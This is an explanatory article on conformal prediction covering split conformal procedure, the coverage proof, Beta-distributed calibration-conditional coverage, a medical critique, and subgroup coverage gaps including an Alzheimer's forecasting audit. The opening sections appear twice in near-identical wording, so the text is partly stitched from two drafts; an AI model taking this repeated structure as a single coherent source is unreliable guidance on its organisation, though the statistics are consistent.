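# Average and worst-subgroup coverage guarantees in conformal prediction

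## What does a conformal coverage guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the true one. The user chooses the rate, for example 90%. The method works with any predictive model, from a linear regression to a large neural network, and assumes very little about the distribution of the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators in the late 1990s. Researchers have since applied it to drug discovery, image classification, language processing and the 2020 US presidential vote. The guaranteed rate is an average, so coverage may be lower for some subgroups of inputs.

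For each input, a conformal method returns a set of possible answers, called a prediction set. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort images of colon tissue into nine types. An ordinary classifier names one type per image, but for one of their images the conformal method returned two, "normal colon mucosa" and "cancer-associated stroma". The first was correct. A larger set indicates less confidence. When the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the prediction set is usually an interval.

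Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, and miscoverage is one minus coverage. The user sets a target coverage of 1 − α, where α is the miscoverage they will tolerate. A target of 90% means α = 0.1.

### Building the set

Most applications use a version called split conformal prediction, because it trains the model only once. It needs a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input, according to the model. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the model's probability for the answer. For a model that forecasts a number, it is usually the distance between the candidate value and the forecast.

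1. Fit the model on one part of the labelled data, or take a model that somebody else has already trained.
2. Set aside n other labelled examples, the calibration set, and compute the score of the true answer for each.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

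Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration images and wants 90% coverage. Then (n+1)(1−α) is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the prediction set for a new image contains every tissue type that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. For an image with 55% for mucosa, 30% for stroma and the remaining 15% spread over the other seven types, the set contains mucosa and stroma.

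The choice of score strongly affects how useful the sets are. Scoring a forecast by its error alone produces intervals of the same width everywhere, even when the data are far noisier in some regions than in others. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise lets the width vary. The average guarantee holds whichever score is used and however accurate the model is. A very poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are very large.

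### Why the average comes out right

The guarantee assumes only that the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, as do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Hulsman (2022) points out in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that the model's training data need not satisfy it. A model trained on data from another hospital or another decade is acceptable as long as the calibration examples resemble the cases to come.

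The proof is short. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new input's true answer, which is still unknown. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal.

- The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score.
- That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ranks k-th or lower among all n+1 scores, counting from the smallest.
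- Exchangeable scores are equally likely to come in any order, so the rank of Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to be 1, 2, …, n+1.
- Coverage is therefore k/(n+1).

Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), coverage is at least 1−α. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so coverage is at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). With α = 0.1, coverage is exactly 90/100 for 99 calibration examples and 91/101, or about 90.1%, for 100. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound may fail.

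The proof also explains the n+1. The new example takes a place in the ranking too, so a threshold that covers exactly 90% of the calibration examples falls slightly short of 90% coverage for new ones. With 99 calibration examples, the correct threshold covers 90 of them, or 90.9%. When the calibration set is very small, the required rank can exceed the number of scores. With eight examples and a 90% target, the procedure requires the ninth smallest of eight scores. The convention is then to set the threshold at infinity and return every possible answer, which certainly includes the truth but is useless as a prediction.

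The score function must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration scores, a condition that is easy to break in practice. If an engineer compares two candidate models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set, the choice of score function depends on the calibration examples but not on the new example. The n+1 scores are then no longer exchangeable, and the guarantee no longer holds.

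### Five kinds of coverage

The probability in this proof runs over three random things at once: the new input, its true answer, and the draw of the calibration set. A statement of "90% coverage" that leaves this out can mislead. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could object to calling its error rate 5%. He separated the kinds of coverage according to what each one holds fixed. Writing C(X) for the prediction set of an input X with true answer Y, the main ones are these:

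| Kind of coverage | Probability | Meaning for the tissue classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average (marginal) | that Y is in C(X) | The rate over all images and all calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn |
| Subgroup | that Y is in C(X), given that X belongs to a stated group or region | The rate among images from one make of scanner |
| Class-conditional | that Y is in C(X), given that Y is a stated class | The rate among images that truly show tumour tissue |
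| Pointwise (often just "conditional") | that Y is in C(X), given that X equals one exact value | The rate for one particular image |
| Calibration-conditional (often "training-conditional") | that Y is in C(X), given the calibration set | The rate over all future images under the one threshold that the hospital actually installed |

These conditions can be combined. For example, coverage of tumour images under the installed threshold fixes both the class and the calibration set. Vovk draws the possible combinations as the corners of a cube.

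Split conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage, the first row, outright. Vovk found that a large enough calibration set also brings calibration-conditional coverage, the last row, close to the target without any change to the method. Subgroup and class-conditional coverage require a different procedure, such as group-wise calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each group or class. Pointwise coverage is harder still. Without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee it at an exact input unless that input has a positive probability of occurring.

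### How far one calibration set can stray

A hospital calibrates once and uses the resulting threshold from then on. If its 99 calibration images happen to be easy, their scores are low, so the threshold is too low and every later prediction set is a little too small. We can calculate the size of this effect exactly under the slightly stronger assumption that the examples are independent draws from one source.

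Treat the model and the score as fixed, and let F(s) be the probability that a fresh example scores s or lower. Once calibration is over the threshold is a known number, the k-th smallest calibration score, and coverage on future data is F evaluated at that number. Now apply F to each calibration score. A continuous random quantity passed through its own distribution function becomes uniform between 0 and 1, and F preserves order. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. That has a textbook distribution, Beta(k, n+1−k). When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, this gives

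calibration-conditional coverage ~ Beta((1−α)(n+1), α(n+1)),

with mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). The model, the task and the kind of data have all dropped out. Only n and α remain. If scores can tie, coverage is at least as good as this law in the sense that every shortfall is no more probable.

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is √(0.09/101), or about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give the hospital coverage below 90%, and 6% give it coverage below 85%. The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many labelled images.

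The result is older than conformal prediction. Hulsman traces it to Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 studied intervals that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Statisticians call these tolerance regions, and quality engineers have used them ever since. Vovk made the link to conformal methods and also gave a simpler bound, under which the probability that coverage falls short of the target by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). He calls this bound "somewhat crude", and it is at ordinary sample sizes. For 99 examples and a shortfall of 5 points, the bound is 61%, while the true probability is 6%. The exact law is therefore the better choice for calibration sets in the hundreds.

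Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds more noise. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) models the number of covered test examples as binomial, with a success rate drawn from the Beta distribution, and gives a million as the number of test examples needed to make the extra noise negligible. Fewer are enough when the calibration set is small. With 99 calibration examples, testing on 1,000 images raises the standard deviation only from 3.0 to 3.1 percentage points, while testing on 100 raises it to 4.2. A measured coverage of 86% on a small test set is therefore no evidence of a problem with the method.

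The Beta law requires independence; exchangeability is not enough. Suppose we draw all 100 labelled images from a bag without replacement, using the first 99 for calibration and the last as the test case. The draws are exchangeable, so average coverage is 90%. But the first 99 images determine which one remains, so coverage given the calibration set is either 100% or zero. It is zero for one calibration set in ten.

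The guarantee on calibration-conditional coverage also depends on using the split version of the method. The original procedure, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for each candidate answer with that answer included in the data. This avoids splitting the data and gives the same average guarantee, but not the same guarantee on calibration-conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, whenever the inputs are continuous, there is a score for which full conformal prediction has zero coverage on a fraction of training sets close to α. They constructed this score for the proof and expect ordinary scores to behave better. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that split conformal prediction was then the only distribution-free method with a known finite-sample guarantee of this kind.

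### The objection from medicine

Textbooks and tutorials often describe conformal prediction as valid for a calibration set of any size, which Kladny and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 2026) think reassures doctors too much. In their view, the average guarantee describes a clinic that recalibrates on a fresh set of labelled cases before each round of predictions. Real clinics calibrate once, or rarely, because expert labels are expensive. Their patients' coverage therefore depends on a single calibration set, and if that set is small, coverage may be far from the target level.

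They tested this on a public collection of colon-tissue images. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, split some of the rest into many small calibration sets, and used the remaining images to measure the coverage each set produced. The target was 90%. Average coverage was above 90% at every calibration set size, as the theory requires. But 19% of the 10-image sets gave coverage under 85%, and such shortfalls disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

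The Beta law predicts these numbers without any image data. With n = 10 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, coverage follows Beta(10, 1), and the chance that coverage is under 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. At n = 200, about 1.5% of calibration sets still give coverage under 85%. The same odds apply to anyone who calibrates on ten examples, so the experiment exposed no defect peculiar to medical images or to that classifier.

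The critique is right on its main point. "Valid for any calibration size" is true of the average over calibration sets, but a clinic with ten labelled images learns very little from this about its own threshold. The paper goes slightly too far when it states that the average guarantee has no implications for the spread of coverage. If average miscoverage is at most 10%, then at most two thirds of calibration sets can have miscoverage of 15% or more, though this bound is too weak to rely on.

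A standard remedy is to ask for a threshold that gives at least 90% coverage with probability 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, where δ might be 5%, rather than 90% coverage on average. Hulsman gives the exact rule. A score is "bad" if it lies in the worst tenth of the score distribution. A threshold yields less than 90% coverage only when it lies below all the bad scores, and the number of bad scores in the calibration set follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability α. A set of 99 contains about ten on average. If the hospital uses the 95th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 90th, coverage falls below 90% only when the calibration set contains four or fewer bad scores, which has a probability of 2.5%. The 94th smallest would fail 6.1% of the time, which is too often for δ = 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues reach much the same threshold by running the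 ordinary procedure at a stricter tolerance α′, which is below α by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n.

The price is larger prediction sets. For a 90% target and δ = 5%, and with no ties, the arithmetic at several sizes is:

| Calibration examples | Ordinary threshold | Calibration sets that give under 85% coverage | Stricter threshold | Average coverage with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
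| 10 | 10th smallest score | 19.7% | none exists | n/a |
| 50 | 46th | 11.2% | 49th | 96.1% |
| 99 | 90th | 6.0% | 95th | 95.0% |
| 200 | 181st | 1.5% | 188th | 93.5% |

With ten calibration examples, even the highest score is too low a threshold for 90% coverage in 35% of draws, so only a set containing every answer can guarantee that coverage with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing it with a smaller set takes at least 29 examples. A clinic with ten images could keep the ordinary threshold and claim only that coverage is at least 74% with 95% confidence, which seems to me the more honest option.

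## What does a conformal coverage guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the true answer. The user chooses the rate, for example 90%. The method works with any predictive model, from a linear regression to a large neural network, and assumes very little about the distribution of the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces it to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators in the late 1990s. Researchers have since applied it to drug discovery, image classification, language processing and the 2020 US presidential vote. The guaranteed rate is an average, so the rate may be lower for some subgroups of inputs.

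For each input, a conformal method returns a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort images of colon tissue into nine types. An ordinary classifier names one type per image, but for one image the conformal method returned two, "normal colon mucosa" and "cancer-associated stroma", of which the first was correct. A larger set indicates less confidence. When the answer is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, the prediction set is usually an interval.

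Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer, and miscoverage is one minus coverage. The user sets a target level, 1 − α, where α is the miscoverage the user will tolerate. A target of 90% means α = 0.1.

### Building the set

Most applications use a version called split conformal prediction, because it trains the model only once. It needs a score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input according to the model. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the model's probability for the answer. For a forecasting model, it is usually the distance between the candidate value and the forecast. The procedure runs as follows.

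1. Fit the model on one part of the labelled data, or take a model that somebody else has already trained.
2. Set aside n other labelled examples, the calibration set, and compute the score of the true answer for each.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

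Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration images and wants 90% coverage. Then (n+1)(1−α) is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the prediction set for a new image contains every tissue type that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives an image 55% for mucosa, 30% for stroma and 15% spread over the other seven types, the set contains mucosa and stroma.

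The choice of score strongly affects how useful the sets are. Scoring a forecast by its plain error produces intervals of the same width everywhere, even if the data are much noisier in some regions than in others. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise lets the width vary. The average guarantee holds with either score and for any model, but a very poor model needs very large sets to reach the same 90% coverage as an excellent one.

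### Why the average comes out right

The guarantee assumes only that the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, as do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Hulsman (2022) points out in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that the model's training data need not satisfy it. A model trained on data from another hospital or another decade is acceptable, as long as the calibration examples come from the same source as the new cases.

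The proof is short. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new input's true answer, which is not yet known. Let k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and suppose for now that k ≤ n and no two scores are equal.

- The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score.
- That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores.
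- Exchangeable scores are equally likely to come in any order, so the rank of Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to be 1, 2, …, n+1.
- Coverage is therefore k/(n+1).

Since k is at least (n+1)(1−α), coverage is at least 1−α. Rounding up to get k adds less than one, so coverage is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). For α = 0.1, coverage is exactly 90/100 with 99 calibration examples and 91/101, or about 90.1%, with 100. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound may not.

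The proof also shows why the procedure uses n+1 rather than n. The new example takes a place in the ranking too, so a threshold that covers exactly 90% of the calibration examples falls slightly short of 90% coverage for the new one. With 99 calibration examples, the correct threshold is the 90th smallest score, which covers 90.9% of them. A very small calibration set can have too few scores for this. With eight examples and a 90% target, the procedure calls for the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The convention is then to set the threshold at infinity and return every possible answer, which guarantees that the set contains the truth but makes it useless.

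The user must choose the score before looking at the calibration data, a condition that is easy to break in practice. If an engineer compares two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration set, the choice of score depends on the calibration examples but not on the new example. The n+1 scores are then no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

### Five kinds of coverage

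The probability in this proof runs over three random things at once: the new input, its true answer, and the draw of the calibration set. A claim of "90% coverage" that leaves this out can mislead. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both could be unhappy with calling its error rate 5%. He separated the kinds of coverage according to what each one holds fixed. With C(X) for the prediction set of an input X whose true answer is Y, the main ones are these:

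| Kind of coverage | Probability | Meaning for the tissue classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average (marginal) | that Y is in C(X) | The rate over all images and all calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn |
| Subgroup | that Y is in C(X), given that X belongs to a stated group or region | The rate among images from one make of scanner |
| Class-conditional | that Y is in C(X), given that Y is a stated class | The rate among images that truly show tumour tissue |
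| Pointwise (often just "conditional") | that Y is in C(X), given that X equals one exact value | The rate for one particular image |
| Calibration-conditional (often "training-conditional") | that Y is in C(X), given the calibration set | The rate over all future images under the one threshold that the hospital actually installed |

A coverage guarantee can combine these conditions. For example, a guarantee for tumour images under the installed threshold fixes both the class and the calibration set. Vovk draws the possible combinations as the corners of a cube.

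Split conformal prediction guarantees average coverage. Vovk found that a large enough calibration set also brings calibration-conditional coverage close to the target, without any change to the method. Subgroup and class-conditional coverage require a different procedure, such as group-wise calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each group or class. Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee of pointwise coverage at an input unless that exact input has a positive probability of occurring.

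### How far one calibration set can stray

A hospital calibrates once and uses the resulting threshold from then on. If its 99 calibration images happened to be easy, their scores are low, so the threshold is too low and every later prediction set is a little too small. An exact formula gives the size of this effect, under the slightly stronger assumption that the examples are independent draws from one source.

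Treat the model and the score as fixed, and let F(s) be the probability that a fresh example scores s or lower. Once calibration is over the threshold is a known number, the k-th smallest calibration score, and coverage on future data is F evaluated at that number. Now apply F to each calibration score. A continuous random quantity passed through its own distribution function becomes uniform between 0 and 1, and F preserves order. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. That has a textbook distribution, Beta(k, n+1−k). When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, this gives

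calibration-conditional coverage ~ Beta((1−α)(n+1), α(n+1)),

with mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2). The model, the task and the kind of data have all dropped out. Only n and α remain. If scores can tie, coverage is at least as good as under this law, in the sense that no shortfall becomes more probable.

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of √(0.09/101), or about 3 percentage points. The hospital's coverage falls below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many labelled images.

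The result is older than conformal prediction. Hulsman traces it to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 studied intervals that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence, now known as tolerance regions. Vovk connected the result to split conformal prediction and also gave a simpler bound, under which the probability that coverage falls short of the target by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²). He calls this bound "somewhat crude", and it is loose at ordinary sample sizes. For 99 examples and a shortfall of 5 points, the bound is 61%, while the true probability is 6%. The exact law is therefore the better choice for calibration sets in the hundreds.

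Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds further noise. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) models the number of covered test examples as binomial, with a success rate drawn from the Beta distribution, and treats the extra noise as negligible with a million or more test examples. That threshold is conservative for small calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, testing on 1,000 images raises the standard deviation of measured coverage only from 3.0 to 3.1 percentage points, while testing on 100 raises it to 4.2. A measured coverage of 86% on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

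The Beta law requires independence, not just exchangeability. Suppose we draw all 100 labelled images from a bag without replacement, using the first 99 for calibration and the last as the test case. The draws are exchangeable, so average coverage is 90%. But the first 99 images determine which one remains, so coverage given the calibration set is either 100% or zero, and it is zero for one calibration set in ten.

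It also matters that the method is the split version. The original procedure, full conformal prediction, retrains the model for each candidate answer, with that answer added to the data. It avoids splitting the data and has the same average guarantee, but its coverage given the training data has no such protection. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, whenever the inputs are continuous, there is a score for which full conformal prediction has zero coverage on a fraction of training sets close to α. They designed that score for the proof and expect ordinary scores to behave better. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) listed split conformal prediction as the only distribution-free method then known to have a finite-sample result of this kind.

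### The objection from medicine

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, which its advocates often cite as an advantage. Kladny and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 2026) think that this reassures doctors too much. In their view, the average guarantee describes a clinic that recalibrates on a fresh set of labelled cases before each round of predictions. Real clinics calibrate once, or rarely, because labelled medical data are scarce. Their patients get the coverage that results from that one calibration set, which may be far from the guaranteed level if the set is small.

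They tested this on a public collection of colon-tissue images. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images, split part of the rest into many small calibration sets, and used the remaining images to measure each set's coverage against a 90% target. Average coverage across the calibration sets was above 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the 10-image sets gave coverage under 85%. This shortfall disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

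The Beta law predicts these numbers from n and α alone. With n = 10 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, coverage follows Beta(10, 1), and the chance of falling under 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. At n = 200, about 1.5% of calibration sets still give coverage under 85%. Anyone using ten calibration examples faces the same odds, so the experiment revealed no defect specific to medical images or to that classifier.

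The critique is right on its main point. "Valid for any calibration size" is true of the average over calibration sets, but a clinic with ten labelled images learns very little from it about its own threshold. Kladny and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that the average guarantee has no implications for the spread of coverage. If average miscoverage is at most 10%, then at most two thirds of calibration sets can have miscoverage of 15% or more, although this bound is too weak to rely on.

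A standard remedy is to choose a threshold that gives at least 90% coverage with probability 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, where δ might be 5%, instead of one that gives 90% coverage on average. Hulsman gives the exact rule for choosing it. A score counts as "bad" if it lies in the worst tenth of the score distribution. A threshold yields less than 90% coverage only when it lies below all the bad scores, and the number of bad scores in the calibration set follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability α. A set of 99 contains about ten on average. If the hospital uses the 95th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 90th, coverage falls below 90% only when the calibration set contains four bad scores or fewer, which has a probability of 2.5%. The 94th smallest would fail 6.1% of the time, too often for δ = 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same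 remedy as running the ordinary procedure at a stricter tolerance α′, which is lower than α by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n.

The price is larger prediction sets. For a 90% target and δ = 5%, and with no ties, the arithmetic at several sizes is:

| Calibration examples | Ordinary threshold | Calibration sets that give under 85% coverage | Stricter threshold | Average coverage with the stricter threshold |
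|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest score | 19.7% | none short of infinity | 100% (every answer kept) |
| 50 | 46th | 11.2% | 49th | 96.1% |
| 99 | 90th | 6.0% | 95th | 95.0% |
| 200 | 181st | 1.5% | 188th | 93.5% |

With ten calibration examples, even the highest score is too low a threshold in 35% of draws, so the only way to guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence is to include every possible answer in the prediction set. Meeting that guarantee with smaller prediction sets takes at least 29 calibration examples. A clinic with ten could keep the ordinary threshold and claim only that coverage is at least 74% with 95% confidence. That figure is poor for a medical device, but ten images can't support a higher one at that confidence level.

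Kladny and colleagues consider calibration-conditional guarantees useful only with very large calibration sets. This seems too pessimistic, because with 200 images the stricter threshold adds 3.5 points of average coverage, a drawback many clinics could accept. Kladny and colleagues criticize the ordinary threshold and the way people describe it, but they exempt a related method, risk-controlling prediction sets. Hulsman shows that for plain miscoverage this method returns the same sets as the stricter threshold.

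The remedy stops working where labels are very scarce. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) address this problem in aircraft design in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. Engineers want to know the error of a predicted failure probability in each region of the aircraft, but their costly datasets contain few samples from some regions. The researchers propose replacing the average guarantee with a probabilistic statement about the particular predictor the engineer has calibrated. This statement remains informative for small calibration sets and approaches the usual guarantee for large ones. When a threshold is set using only one region's data, the relevant n is the number of calibration examples from that region, regardless of the size of the whole dataset.

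## How low can coverage fall in a small subgroup while the average holds?

The average guarantee limits how low coverage can fall in a subgroup, but the limit loosens as the group gets smaller and disappears once the group's share of the inputs is α or less. With a 90% target, prediction sets can reach exactly 90% coverage on average and still miss the true answer for every member of a group that makes up 10% of the inputs. Most measured gaps are far smaller, typically 3 to 10 percentage points.

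### The limit

Let π be the group's share of all inputs, m the miscoverage inside the group and r the miscoverage among everyone else. If average miscoverage is α, then

α = π·m + (1−π)·r.

Since r cannot be negative, π·m is at most α, so the group's miscoverage m is at most α/π. Miscoverage also cannot exceed 1, so the limit is min(1, α/π). When α/π is below 1, the group's coverage can fall short of the target by at most α/π − α = α(1−π)/π.

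*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the same argument in a short proof. It gives the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% average coverage but 0% coverage for patients under 25, because higher coverage for older patients makes up the difference.

Suppose the target coverage is 90% and a subgroup makes up 5% of the inputs. If coverage is 52% in the subgroup and 92% elsewhere, the average is 0.05 × 52% + 0.95 × 92% = 90%. The average is also about 90% if coverage is zero in the subgroup and 94.7% elsewhere. An engineer who monitors only overall coverage cannot distinguish either case from one in which every group has 90% coverage.

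The lowest coverage that the average permits is:

| Group's share of inputs | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary split conformal prediction can reach these values. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the inputs and all of its scores are higher than those of the other inputs. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold lies at the 90th percentile of all scores, which is the median of the group's scores. Coverage is then 50% in the group and 100% elsewhere. If the group makes up only 5%, the threshold lies below all its scores, and its coverage is zero.

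Once a threshold is fixed, the α in the limit is that threshold's actual miscoverage rate. If an unlucky calibration set leaves a hospital with 85% coverage overall, coverage could be as low as 25% in a group that makes up a fifth of its patients.

The same limit implies that guaranteeing 99.5% coverage on average is enough to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the inputs, including groups nobody has thought to name. Barber and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory because the prediction sets become extremely wide. A finite threshold at the 99.5% level also requires at least 199 calibration examples.

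### Why one threshold fails some groups

A group's coverage is the fraction of its scores at or below the common threshold. For a 90% target, this threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of all scores pooled. If the group's own 90th percentile is higher, its coverage is below 90%, and statisticians say the group has a heavier upper tail. The group's average error need not be larger, because coverage depends only on the share of scores above the threshold.

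For example, suppose a forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for 95% of inputs and 2 for the remaining 5%. If the score is the size of the error, the threshold for 90% average coverage is about 1.72. Coverage is then 91.5% for the majority and 61% for the minority, which would need a threshold of 3.29 to reach 90%.

More calibration data does not help. It brings the estimated threshold closer to 1.72, but the minority still needs 3.29. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, express this as a bound. Let q be the common threshold, q′ the threshold that the group needs, and f the density of the group's scores. If f does not increase between q and q′, then

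f(q′)·(q′−q) ≤ shortfall ≤ f(q)·(q′−q).

In the example, the bounds are 16 and 43 percentage points, and the actual shortfall is 29. The formula does not include the size of the calibration set.

A better score can reduce the problem. Dividing each error by a correct estimate of the local noise would put both groups in the example on the same scale and close the coverage gap between them. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, prove a more general version of this result. They replace each score with its percentile among the scores expected for that input. If those percentiles were exact and the scores continuous, one threshold would give every group the same coverage. In practice the percentiles come from a fitted model, so the formal guarantee still applies only to average coverage.

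### Gaps in large groups

Large datasets give the clearest evidence that these gaps are real, because sampling noise is small. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) predicted whether people had ever had a heart attack, using data from 442,067 respondents to a US health survey, 5.7% of whom reported one. With a 90% target, coverage was 86% for men and 82% for adults over 60.

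Each test set contained 88,413 people, so chance can explain only a fraction of a percentage point of the shortfall for men. If men are about half of the respondents, coverage for women must be about 94%. The limit would have allowed men's coverage to fall to 80%. Separate thresholds for each sex, and for each combination of sex and age band, brought every group to the target coverage. Even the smaller groups in this dataset had plenty of calibration data.

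Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, found a gap of similar size in forecasts of county turnout at the 2016 US presidential election. The forecasting model had no geographic information. Coverage was 91% overall but ranged from 87% in the West to 95% in the Midwest. Separate thresholds for the four regions narrowed the range to 88–91%. These figures come from one random split of the data, but the regional thresholds also did better in repeated simulations.

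### The Alzheimer's audit

The most detailed study of the problem so far is the audit by Zhong, Wang and colleagues, which tests forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025) had already found a coverage gap in this area when forecasting changes in brain volume, in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*. Bands calibrated on the whole population covered less than the target for groups defined by diagnosis and by APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Bands calibrated separately for each group were wider where necessary and reached the target.

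The newer audit covers more groups and looks for the cause. It used data from 400 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and 658 in OASIS-3, a long-running study of ageing and dementia. A model used one baseline visit to forecast each person's measurements 12, 24 and 48 months later. ADNI had 26 measurements of amyloid, tau, brain degeneration and cognition, and OASIS-3 had seven. A visit counted as a success only if every available measurement lay inside its band.

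The experiments tested two very different forecasters: a latent ODE, which models a patient's progress as a differential equation, and a normalizing flow, which learns the joint probability distribution of the measurements. Both were run on ten separate folds of patients. In ADNI, each fold used about 290 people for fitting, 73 for calibration and 37 for testing.

The audit covered nine attributes:

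- Genetic risk: whether a person carries APOE4, and how many copies.
- Demographics: sex, age, education and race.
- Clinical severity: diagnosis, a dementia rating called CDR-SB, and a cognitive test called MMSE.

For every attribute except sex, the researchers named the highest-risk group, such as people with two copies of APOE4 or people aged 80 and over, before looking at coverage. For sex they chose men by convention. Choosing the group in advance matters because an analyst who searches many groups for the worst one will find low coverage by chance alone. OASIS-3 lacked the diagnosis attribute, so there were 17 combinations of cohort and attribute. With two forecasters and two coverage targets, 90% and 95%, that made 68 tests.

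Coverage in the groups defined by genetic risk or clinical severity was on average 6.1 points below the target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). In the demographic groups, the average shortfall was 0.0 points (interval −1.9 to 1.7), because higher coverage in some groups offset shortfalls of about 5 points for people aged 80 and over and up to 9 points for people with little education.

To test the heavy-tail explanation, the researchers computed the ratio of each group's own threshold to the population threshold. Among groups with enough data, coverage fell as this ratio rose, with a correlation of −0.83 over 90 cases. This supports the explanation, but the ratio and coverage measure nearly the same thing, since a group whose own 90th percentile is far above the population threshold must have low coverage. The correlation does not explain why forecasts for sicker patients produce more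 large errors.

Results for the flow model on ADNI at the 90% target show how much the groups differed. The table also includes the repair that the researchers propose:

| Group | Test visits | Population band | Separate band for the group | Repaired band | Width of repaired band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% | 1.6× |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% | 1.2× |
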